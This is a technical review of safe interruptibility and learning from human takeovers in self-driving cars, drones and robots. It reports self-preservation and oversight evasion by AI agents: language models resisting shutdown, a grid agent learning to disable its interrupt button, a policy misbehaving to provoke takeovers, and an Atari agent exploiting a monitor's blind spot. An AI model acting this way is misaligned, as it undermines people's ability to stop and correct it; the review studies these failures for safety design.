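The thought experiment applies to only some learners. An agent that maximises the reward it receives loses points when the operator refuses a strike, but it would also have to discover that attacking the operator helps, either by trying it many times in training or by planning with a model that includes the operator. A Q-learner whose log recorded each refused strike as a replaced action would have no incentive to attack anyone. The tower is the more useful part of the story because it shows that penalising one way of escaping interruption leaves the others open.

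*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends the more general defence of building stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't tamper with them. A brake pedal that works without the driving software meets this standard, but a car with such a pedal can still learn to avoid the roads where its driver tends to brake.

There is some evidence that language models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems until a script was due to shut them down. The three most capable models carried on in 88% to 95% of trials. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting completely when told exactly how to comply. The experiment tested how trained models responded to a shutdown notice,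 not how repeated interruptions change a learner, so it provides little evidence about cars and drones that learn in use.

### Cars that learn from each other's interruptions

Interruptions that wouldn't bias a single Q-learner can bias it when other learners share the road. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Adam's car drives ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns that following closely is worth the small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. As a result, Adam can't slow down safely if it later snows.

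Q-learning is unaffected by an override only when the override replaces the learning car's own action. Bob never touched his controls, so his car's log contains no interruptions to correct for, and the car learns from Adam's braking as if it were ordinary traffic behavior.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the point with a smaller game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and picks at random with probability ε, while interruptions force it to play 1 with probability θ. If the first agent plays 0, its chance of a reward is

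(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε at 0.2, this is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when θ is 0.9. The same action in the same state earns a tenth as much because another agent is being interrupted.

One remedy is for every agent to learn the value of *joint actions*, which are combinations of all the agents' actions. Bob's car would then store separate values for "I keep my distance and Adam's car brakes" and "I keep my distance and Adam's car drives on". El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning over joint actions meets their definition of safety. But the table of values grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten cars with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions in every state.

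The other remedy is to discard every step in which anyone was interrupted. Each agent then needs a signal that shows when another agent is interrupted. In the remaining steps, an agent's action leads to each outcome with the same probability as if nobody ever interrupted. In the example, Bob's car no longer gains speed by following closely and receives only the penalty.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each update is free of bias and that the agents still explore enough, but not that the cars end up driving well. They note that interruptions can still influence which of several stable patterns the cars settle into, because some situations come up more often than others.

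Discarding interrupted steps can also introduce a bias. The proof requires an interruption to depend only on the situation and the actions chosen in it, not on what happens next. Suppose a car skids on 20 of 100 passes through an icy bend, and the driver grabs the wheel each time within the same time step. Discarding those steps leaves 80 passes without a skid, from which the car learns that the bend is never slippery. Gating an adaptive controller's data has a similar effect on wet roads.

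On a public road, it is doubtful whether cars could share the override signal and whether they should exclude overrides from learning. Adam's car would have to broadcast his overrides to cars of every make. If each of 100 cars were independently interrupted in 1% of steps, and every car discarded all of those steps, only 37% of the data would remain, so cars would have to discard only the steps in which nearby cars were interrupted. Bob's car also arguably should learn how people brake. Suppose Adam's software never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, and Bob's car reacts in half a second and can brake at 6. Bob's car then needs a gap of only 0.75 metres to avoid a collision. If Adam himself brakes at 6, it needs 7.5 metres at a speed of 15 metres per second. If Bob's car had discarded all of Adam's braking, it would have no data from which to learn that it needed the larger gap.

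### Continuing in a simulated world

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When an operator presses the button, the software disconnects the agent from the real sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation, where it continues its task and keeps receiving reward. Meanwhile, the operator moves the real machine by remote control. After the interruption, a frozen copy of the policy steers the machine back to its task while the original continues to learn in the simulation. Once the machine reaches a state that gives the highest reward seen so far, the original takes over again.

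The experiment used a grid where the agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points. When a simulated human interrupted it during training, the agent learned to disable the interrupt button first and earned 9,945. When interruptions switched the agent to a simulation, it left the button alone and was credited with 9,967, although the machine spent 263 steps away from its task.

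The agent that disabled the button used ordinary Q-learning, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong. The likely explanation is that the human moved the agent around the grid, and the agent did not treat those moves as replacements for its own actions. It then treated the interruptions as part of the grid and learned to prevent them, as it would anything else in the grid that reduced its reward.

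Returning the agent to reality can cause problems. Without the frozen copy, the agent had to find its own way back and earned a reward of 9,758. It didn't learn to disable the button in 10,000 trials, although doing so would have earned more. In a version with the button elsewhere and no penalty per step, the agent without the frozen copy disabled the button every time, while an agent using the full method still did not. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method always works, and it requires a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality. If the simulated task is easier than the real one, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted.

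A simulation built from a car's sensor data will leave out whatever the sensors missed. If the driver braked for a pedestrian the car hadn't detected, the simulated car would drive through the empty space and earn its usual reward.

### Memory after an interruption

An interruption can also harm a policy that has stopped learning. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, study drones that avoid other aircraft using a *recurrent* policy, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. The memory helps when traffic data arrive late or not at all. During an override, the network keeps updating its memory while someone else's manoeuvres determine what it senses, so the memory may represent the traffic poorly at handback. An inaccurate memory leads to worse actions, which take the drone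 along a different path and distort the memory further. This resembles integrator windup, in which a lane keeper's stored correction grows while the driver steers.

In simulation, interruptions raised the risk of collision after handback. Conrad and colleagues tested three networks that receive information about the interruption and process it separately. The best one cut collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with the standard recurrent policy, and performed no worse when nobody interrupted. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in a horizontal plane and controlled only its rate of turn, so the benefit may differ on a real aircraft. The result shows that an algorithm can be safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense and still be dangerous in the seconds after handback.

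### Where the guarantees run out

The proofs describe what happens after unlimited experience. With little data, Q-learning can avoid interruptions too. Suppose all its estimates for the short route start at 0 and the driver interrupts the first five short trips, which has a probability of about 3%. The car has never seen the reward of 10, so it takes the long route. If it picks a route at random on 1% of trips, it will complete a short trip only about once in 400 trips, which is more than six months at two trips a day. More exploration would speed this up, but few people would want a car to take random actions in traffic.

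Neural networks weaken the guarantees further. Unlike a table, which stores each value separately, a network uses the same weights for different situations, so an update from an interrupted trip can change values elsewhere. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest training more often on data from long uninterrupted stretches, but leave this for future work. The maximum in Q-learning's target is another weakness. If the driver always takes over at a certain spot, the network must estimate what its own action would have earned there, and taking the maximum favours overestimates.

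Many practical algorithms also use *multi-step returns*, which add up the real rewards over several steps and then use an estimate for the rest. In the two-route example, a two-step return from the junction is 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the others, so Q-learning values the short route at 5, as Sarsa does. Ending the sum where the interruption begins, and using the estimated value from that point, restores the value of 10. Leike and colleagues avoided the problem by using single steps. With three-step returns, their agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which means it was no longer ignoring modifications.

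An agent that plans need not resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an ideal planner, which learns to act well in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible, though only on average over time. No real computer could run this planner. Whether a practical planner resists depends on its model of the world. If the model includes the driver's takeovers on the short route, the planner will value that route at 5, but if it predicts only what the car does when it carries out a command, the value will be 10. Policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are harder to make safe. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether this could easily be done for all of them, and A2C's behaviour in the off-switch test justifies the doubt.

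### When the interruption was justified

All of this theory assumes that the interruption carries no information about the task. Orseau and Armstrong make this explicit by assuming that the operator has designed a correct reward function, which is rarely a safe assumption for a car.

Suppose the driver takes over on the short route because the car fails to slow down for a school crossing, and the reward function has no term for crossings. A car trained with Q-learning will keep taking the short route and rely on the driver each time. Over 1,000 trips the driver has to step in 500 times, and a driver who catches 99% of the failures will miss five. A car trained with Sarsa takes the long route and avoids all five. But it would also take the long route if the driver had taken over only out of impatience, so its choice is right in this case by luck.

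A developer could correct the reward function or train the system on the takeover itself, as *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does with interventions by an expert controller. Either choice means the system is no longer strictly indifferent to interruptions. Thorstad argues that strict solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. A common definition of the goal requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it.

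The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi that stops and calls a remote operator when it can't interpret a junction. The car is seeking an interruption, and its passengers would want it to. An agent indifferent to interruption would have no reason to call unless its designer rewarded the call separately, and if that reward were too large, the car would call for help at junctions it could handle alone.

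## Learning from takeovers on purpose

At the school crossing, a car that ignores interruptions keeps relying on its driver, and a car that counts them takes another road. Neither learns to slow down. To teach a car to slow down there, a developer has to use the takeover as training data. The methods differ mainly in what they record when a person steps in.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a parked van, and the driver takes the wheel and steers 0.3 to the left. The software could record any of the following:

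- The driver's action, as a label: in this situation, steer 0.3 to the left.
- A penalty on the action the driver blocked: going straight here costs 10 points.
- A value for each action: steering left is worth 1 and going straight is worth −1.
- Only the takeover: something the car did shortly before was bad.

The driver has the least to do when the system records only that a takeover happened, because hitting the brakes is enough. But the car then has to learn by trial and error what it should have done.

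### The driver's action as a label

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy on recordings of people driving. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from it. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, where every later step is also wrong. In 10 seconds, at 10 steps a second, it will take about 5 wrong steps on average. If it could recover after a single wrong step, the average would be 0.1.

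DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the policy drive and having an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into. The developer adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats the cycle. During data collection, control switches at random between the policy and the expert. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, call this unrealistic with a real person. A driver would struggle to steer well if the wheel worked only some of the time.

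In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until the person decides to take over, and training uses only what the person does. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) reports that HG-DAgger's developers tested it by driving a vehicle on a straight road.

HG-DAgger suits a car better, but it doesn't use the stretches in which the policy drove acceptably. It also trains the policy to steer left without using the fact that going straight at the van was wrong. And if the developer starts from a large set of ordinary recordings, a few takeovers may hardly affect the result. For example, 1,000 steps of takeovers added to 36,000 steps of ordinary driving make up less than 3% of the data. A variant called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) gives the takeovers more weight. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI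 Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports that IWR completed 64% of trips in simulated driving tests and HG-DAgger 4%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

### A penalty on the blocked action

In *human intervention reinforcement learning*, a person watches the agent and blocks any action that would be catastrophic, substituting a safe one. The agent then receives a penalty instead of its usual reward, so it learns that the person objected. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions, then permanently takes over the job of watching the agent.

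*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the agent during an opening phase of about four and a half hours. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It never broke either rule. In Road Runner, where the rule was not to die on the first level, the method cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

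The researchers compared this with an agent that received the penalty but that nobody blocked after the initial human phase. It never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn. In Pong, they traced the problem to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. After an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting forbidden actions completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. A car that learns in use could similarly forget an old penalty once takeovers become rare, so a penalty is a poor substitute for a lasting check on the car's commands.

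Saunders and colleagues also estimate the human time needed:

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

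The same arithmetic is discouraging for cars. If a fairly good car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and averages 50 kilometres an hour, collecting 120 examples takes 2,400 hours of supervised driving.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method that Peng, Mo and colleagues propose, needs no reward function. Like Q-learning, it learns values Q(s, a), but they come from takeovers. Each step of training goes as follows:

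1. The policy observes the state s and proposes an action a_n.
2. If the person does not intervene, the car carries out a_n. The software stores s, a_n and the next state s′ in the *novice buffer*.
3. If the person has taken over, the car carries out the person's action a_h. The software stores s, both actions and s′ in the *human buffer*.
4. The software draws equal numbers of stored steps from the two buffers and adjusts Q to reduce the loss below.
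5. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q.

The loss is the sum of two parts:

L_label = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

L_spread = (Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

L_label uses only the human buffer. It pulls the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the blocked action towards −1. L_spread uses both buffers, where a is the action the car carried out. It is the usual Q-learning rule without the reward, and it spreads the labels to states in which nobody intervened.

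In the van example, steering left gets a value of 1 and going straight gets −1. One step earlier, before the driver intervened, going straight took the car to the point of the takeover. With γ at 0.99, L_spread gives that earlier step a value of 0.99, because the best action at the van is now the driver's, which has a value of 1. The value 100 steps before the takeover is about 0.37. The policy therefore tends to favour paths that lead to situations where someone has shown it what to do.

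These values apply once the policy has learned to steer left. For continuous actions such as steering, the software can't compare every possible angle, so it uses the policy's choice in place of the maximum. While that choice is to go straight, the earlier step gets −0.99, which temporarily discourages the policy from approaching the van at all.

At the school crossing, PVP learns a value of 1 for braking and −1 for driving on. Once the policy brakes there by itself, it has no incentive to avoid the road.

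Removing any of three parts of the method reduced the share of completed trips. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, it fell from 86% to 22% without L_spread. In another simulator, CARLA, it fell from 73% to 33% either without the novice buffer or when the software no longer drew equally from the two buffers. Equal draws keep brief but important demonstrations in use. Without equal draws, a policy sometimes failed to accelerate from a standstill even though the person had shown it how several times.

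PVP needs the person's actions and the policy's actions on the same scale, and the policy has to keep proposing actions while the person drives. On a drone, the pilot's stick movements may not correspond to the policy's outputs. If the policy outputs thrust and rates of rotation, a developer would have to log the thrust and rates that the pilot's stick movements produced, along with those the policy proposed in the background.

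### HACO's cost for takeovers

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the earlier method that Li, Peng and Zhou developed, also values the person's action above the policy's, but it doesn't fix the values at 1 and −1. It adds a bonus for varied behaviour and a cost for causing takeovers. The policy maximises

Q + bonus − Q_int

where Q_int is the expected total of future takeover costs. The software charges a cost only at the first step of each takeover:

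C = 1 − cos φ

Each action can be drawn as an arrow whose two coordinates are steering and acceleration, and φ is the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and C is 2. If both accelerate by 0.5 but the person also steers 0.5 to the left, C is 0.29.

This cost is meant to allow for slow reactions. By the time a person takes over, the car may already be correcting its mistake, so the two actions are similar and the cost is small. But the cost doesn't depend on the length of the arrows. If the car brakes at 0.1 and the person brakes at 1.0, the cost is zero, even though the weak braking may have been the reason for the takeover.

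### Results in simulators

Li, Peng and Zhou trained HACO in the MetaDrive driving simulator with one person at a steering wheel in each run. Training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 14 of them. The policy then completed 83% of trips on roads it had not seen. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from a reward without human help, reached 82% after a million steps, while HACO trained for 30,000. SAC also crashed about 2,760 times in training, compared with 30 times for HACO.

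Five students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised PVP's training. In MetaDrive, the supervisor drove with a keyboard for 14,600 of 40,000 steps, or about 24 of 67 simulated minutes. PVP completed 86% of test trips. TD3, the algorithm it is built on, completed 70% after a million steps with an ordinary reward. In CARLA, PVP completed 73%, IWR 60%, HG-DAgger 47% and HACO 40%. In a version of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes.

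Despite its advantage in completed trips, PVP crashed more often than TD3 in MetaDrive, averaging 0.90 crashes per test trip against 0.47. Peng, Mo and colleagues also report results for the best version of each policy saved during training, which makes all the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the version in advance.

Later methods build on these two. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) presents H-DSAC, a version of PVP in which Q gives a range of likely values instead of a single number. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC completed 83% of trips with 0.31 crashes per trip, while PVP completed 80% with 0.65.

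*Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extends HACO's approach with a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind, for example by braking suddenly. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, January 2026) presents RAIL, which penalises takeovers, replays them more often in training and adds an automatic safety layer. In the RAIL tests, RAIL and the 2024 method each completed 85% of MetaDrive trips.

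Because these papers use the same simulator and some of the same methods, it is possible to check how consistent their results are. The table gives the share of MetaDrive test trips that each method completed:

| Method | Li, Peng and Zhou | Peng, Mo and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues | Wasif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| IWR | 64% | 47% | 70% | 61% |
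| HACO | 83% | 14% | not tested | 83% |
| PVP | not tested | 86% | 80% | not tested |

HACO's results differ most between tests. The test with the low score used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, which may explain part of the difference. The scenes also varied, and several of the results come from a single run. IWR beat HG-DAgger every time, so giving takeovers extra weight probably helps. A three-point difference, like the one between H-DSAC and PVP, is too small to mean much.

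### Results on real vehicles

Peng, Liu and Zhou tested PVP4Real, their extension of PVP, on a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot. The extension adds an imitation term that pulls the policy directly towards the person's actions. Each task took about seven minutes of human supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor using only colour and depth images, with obstacles and people in its way. It made 20 attempts at each of four exercises:

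| Exercise | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

In the other task, the robots followed a walking person. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 100 attempts, including 20 in which the person turned sharply, which it had never encountered in training. Behaviour cloning failed in all 20 sharp-turn attempts.

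These results show that the method can work with real cameras and moving people. But 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high for a car. The real-world tests also compared the method only with behaviour cloning. They left out HG-DAgger, which also corrects the policy while it drives, so they can't show how much of the gain came from PVP's values. Peng, Liu and Zhou compared their method with more alternatives in MetaDrive, where it needed less intervention than PVP. In those tests, however, a trained driving policy stood in for the human supervisor.

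Li, Wang and colleagues trained H-DSAC in conditions closer to ordinary driving, using an unmanned ground vehicle on Tianjin University's campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The operator could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 2.8 hours, although the researchers describe it as about two hours.

Takeovers were frequent at first and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the training began to include more complex situations with pedestrians and cyclists, but by 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route alone. It then drove a second route that it had not trained on. Other software gave the policy the vehicle's position in the lane and the distances to obstacles, so the policy learned to steer, accelerate and brake, but not to interpret camera images. Li, Wang and colleagues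 give no success rate for the road tests and do not compare H-DSAC with another method on the road, so the experiment shows that such training is feasible, but not how reliable the trained policy is.

### The takeover as the reward

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues trained a real car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it drove before its safety driver took over. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its reward is simple enough to show what behavior this kind of signal encourages.

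A parked car covers no distance, so this reward doesn't teach a car to stand still. It can teach a car to drive slowly, however. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, earns 1 point per metre and never needs a takeover at 5 metres per second. With γ at 0.99, driving at that speed is worth 50 points. At 10 metres per second, the car earns 1 point per step, and its driving is worth

1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

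where p is the chance of a takeover in each step. The higher speed is worth more if the driver takes over less than about once every 10 seconds. With γ at 0.999, the driver has to take over less than about once every 100 seconds. A designer who makes the learner more far-sighted also makes it more cautious.

A reward that only penalizes takeovers is worse, because a parked car gets the best score. Adding a reward for finishing the trip helps, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and a takeover loses 20. A skilled car that causes a takeover on 20% of trips averages 6 points, so it will drive. A beginner that causes one on 80% of trips averages −6, so it would score higher by staying parked, but then it would gain no driving experience and never become skilled.

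### What a takeover penalty teaches

When HACO's developers changed its takeover cost to a constant 1 for every takeover, the trained car never left its starting point. The car drove straight at the edge of the road when they removed the cost. Someone had always taken over there during training, so the learned values reflected the person's driving as well as the policy's.

Each of these results comes from a single run. Li, Peng and Zhou blame the parked car on late reactions, which meant the penalty fell on actions that were already correct. The beginner's incentive to stay parked would explain it equally well, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

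Rewarding takeovers also fails. Peng, Mo and colleagues first tried giving PVP a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the blocked one. The software could not use the −1, because reinforcement learning requires data on what happened after an action, and nobody carried out the blocked one. With only the +1 left, the policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always take over.

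Between these extremes, fewer takeovers may mean that a policy has become safer, that it has merely become timid, or that it has learned to make mistakes the supervisor doesn't notice. A policy can become timid for reasons other than the penalty. HACO's policies drove slowly and gave way often, which their developers attribute to the demonstrations, because a person who takes over when a car is in danger usually slows it down.

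In RAIL, penalising the policy for using the automatic safety layer made the car drive faster and complete more trips. When Wasif and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy relied on the layer too much. Its average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 kilometres per hour, and the share of completed trips fell from 85% to 74%. The effect of a penalty depends partly on what the intervention does. If interventions slow the car down, penalising the policy for relying on them can speed it up.

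Mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice are harder to find. Peng, Mo and colleagues prove a limit on how often unwanted actions occur in training, and it shows how the problem can arise. The expected number, with later actions counting for less, is at most

(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

where κ is the rate at which the person lets an unwanted action through, ψ is the share of steps in which the person drives, and ε is the person's own error rate. Suppose κ is 0.001, ε is 0.01, ψ is 0.37 and γ is 0.99. The limit is then 0.47.

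A policy can lower ψ by driving better or by replacing obvious mistakes with ones that are hard to see from the driver's seat, such as following the car ahead half a second too closely. If ψ falls to 0.10 while κ rises to 0.004, takeovers drop by almost three quarters, but the limit on unwanted actions rises to 0.50.

In the Road Runner experiment, the learner found such a gap. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer to kill it in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

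The agent tried many things without intending to deceive anyone, and the reward reinforced those that the Blocker missed. The experiment is only indirect evidence about human supervisors, because the Blocker was a neural network and a person might have noticed the new behavior. But a person who watches a car for hours will also miss things, and a policy that trains on takeovers has no other information about its mistakes.

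To tell these outcomes apart, a developer needs measurements that don't depend on takeovers. Average speed and trip time show whether the car is too cautious. Following distances, clearance to cyclists and stops at red lights show mistakes that the supervisor missed. The simulator studies have such a measurement, because the simulator counts every crash whether or not the person reacts. The campus test in Tianjin relied more on the falling takeover rate, which can fall either because the car drives better or because its faults are harder to see.

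### When to learn from a takeover

Indifference to interruption is appropriate when a takeover has nothing to do with how well the car was driving. An owner may take the wheel because a mountain road is fun to drive. Penalizing the car for that takeover could teach it to avoid the road, while an indifferent learner would not change its behavior.

Penalties suit a training programme where safety drivers take over only to correct mistakes and the developer also measures speed and safety directly. They are much riskier in a car that keeps learning after it is sold, because the owner takes over for many reasons and nobody checks what the car learns from each takeover.

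PVP falls between the two. It lowers the value of the blocked action but adds no separate penalty for reaching a place where drivers take over, so a trained policy has less incentive to avoid such places. It trains the policy to copy whatever the person did there. The developer wants this at a school crossing, but an owner who often pulls over at a bakery would teach the car to stop there too. PVP also assumes that the person always shows the right action, although drivers may react late or unnecessarily.

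A developer who retrains offline can first sort the takeovers, using the reasons drivers give on the screen or a review of the recordings. The training can then use corrections as labels or values and treat the rest as replaced actions. If a car updates its own policy within minutes, it is probably safer for it to default to indifference and learn only from takeovers the driver has marked as corrections.

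## Late, needless and missing interventions

Sorting takeovers before training is difficult because a log doesn't record why the driver took over or which of the car's earlier decisions, if any, was wrong. If the driver did nothing, the log doesn't show whether the driver approved or was looking elsewhere.

### Why most takeovers may be needless

Suppose a developer divides 100,000 miles of driving into one-mile segments. The car makes a mistake that needs intervention in 1 segment in 1,000, or 100 in all. Drivers catch 90% of these mistakes, and they intervene needlessly in 0.5% of the other segments. The log contains 90 needed takeovers and about 500 needless ones, so about 15% of the takeovers were needed.

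The developer now improves the car until it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Drivers catch 9 of the remaining 10 mistakes, but they still intervene needlessly about 500 times, so the share of takeovers that are needed falls to about 2%. Training on every takeover may therefore help an early version of a car but harm a later one, even if the drivers behave the same way.

Real drivers may relax as they come to trust the car. To keep the share of takeovers that are needed at 15%, however, they would have to cut needless takeovers tenfold and still catch 90% of the car's mistakes. Trust is more likely to reduce both the number of needless takeovers and the share of mistakes that drivers catch.

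Comparing drivers at the same place across a large fleet can reduce the problem of needless takeovers. If 40 cars pass a junction and each driver has a 0.5% chance of a needless takeover, the chance of three or more needless takeovers is about 1 in 900. Three takeovers there are therefore good evidence of a real fault, unless something misleads all the drivers in the same way, such as a patch of fresh tar that looks like a pothole.

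### Late reactions

A needed takeover often comes late. For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry at 15 metres per second should start braking 40 metres away, at 2.8 metres per second squared. If the driver waits to see whether the car will brake and takes over at 25 metres, they have to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. A policy that copies the recording of this drive learns to drive on for the extra 15 metres and then brake hard.

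In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) model the expert's decision to intervene at time t as depending on the danger at time t − k*, where k* is an unknown reaction delay. They propose two remedies for this delay.

The first is *backtracking*. The software keeps the last M steps in memory, and when the expert intervenes, it replaces the car's actions in those steps with a gradual transition to the expert's. If the car was steering straight four steps ago and the expert now steers 0.4 to the left, an even transition gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the steps between. Bi and colleagues recorded four frames a second, so the correction begins three quarters of a second earlier. Backtracking assumes that the car's action at the start of the window was still right. M is the same for every takeover, so the labels start the correction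 too early if the expert reacted at once.

The second remedy splits the policy in two. One network predicts a *sub-goal*, a description of the situation the car should be in a fixed time later, and another chooses the action that leads there. A driver who reacts late steers differently from one who reacts in time, but both usually end up back in the lane, so the delay changes the sub-goal less than it changes the steering. Of the intervals tested, from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds ahead, 1.25 seconds worked best. The second network couldn't learn to reach sub-goals much further ahead.

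When Bi and colleagues tested the two remedies in the CARLA simulator, the car went longest without intervention with both combined. That measure depends on the expert, who stepped in only for a likely crash or lane departure, and the tests ignored traffic lights and stop signs. They also tried backtracking on a one-tenth-scale truck among pedestrians. The only result they report from that test is that the amount of intervention data fell during training. They describe their method of approximating the right action as heuristic.

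### Looking for a reason

Backtracking changes the labels for a fixed time before every takeover, whether or not the car had made a mistake. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, first look for a reason for the takeover in the behaviour of other road users. They assume that a learned policy tends to fail when a road user does something that was rare in its training.

A network trained on the policy's past experience predicts 1,000 plausible positions, one second ahead, for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the recording. If the real position has a probability below 0.01% given those predictions, the software marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It treats the period from the first unfamiliar moment to the takeover as the reason for the takeover. If nobody did anything unfamiliar, the software classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

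To test this, the researchers took 2,400 frames from normal driving and treated each as a casual takeover. The software correctly found no reason for the takeover in 92.5% of them, or in 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres. In the example above, a filter that discards 92.5% of the needless takeovers and keeps every needed one would raise the share of takeovers that were needed from 15% to 71%, but for the improved car it would raise that share from 2% to only about 20%.

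Real needless takeovers are probably harder to recognise than these frames. Drivers rarely grab the wheel at random and are more likely to do it when a cyclist wobbles or a van edges forward, situations that may also be unfamiliar to the software. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many needed takeovers the filter keeps.

In another test, the car's perception system missed rubbish on the road and a simulated driver stopped for it. The software found no reason for the stop in 94.7% of 600 such frames. This is the intended result, because retraining the policy doesn't help a car that can't detect the obstacle. The software would presumably also class the swerve around an undetected pothole as casual. The developer can safely leave such takeovers out of policy training, but should pass them to the engineers who work on perception.

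If the software does find a reason for the intervention, such as a pedestrian dashing out, it rebuilds the scene in a simulator and trains the policy there. The pedestrian and other road users follow their recorded paths until the dash begins. From then on, in each attempt, the simulator randomly either replays the recorded dash or lets a behaviour model control the pedestrian, who then probably does something else. This variation is meant to stop the policy from learning that every pedestrian will dash out.

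The researchers reconstructed 100 scenes in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road and 100 in which a car cuts in sharply. They trained a policy on fewer than 5% of the scenes of each kind, and it passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cut-in tests. A policy trained by replaying the recordings passed 55% and 58%.

Starting the training at the moment of the takeover barely improved the policy, because its mistake usually came earlier. Starting at a random moment made the car timid, and it got stuck in 39% of the crossing tests. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either. All these tests took place in a simulator, and the policies received the positions of other road users directly, but the results are good evidence that the moment of a takeover is a poor guide to when the mistake happened.

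### Rewriting the record before training

Zhou and colleagues use the takeover to find a difficult scene, then train with a simulated reward, without using what the driver did next. Ren and colleagues, who work with logs from production cars, use the driver's correction but change its timing where that seems to help.

The researchers' cars save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Problems with navigation account for 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. After removing damaged recordings, they had 11,162 segments with about 4 million usable frames.

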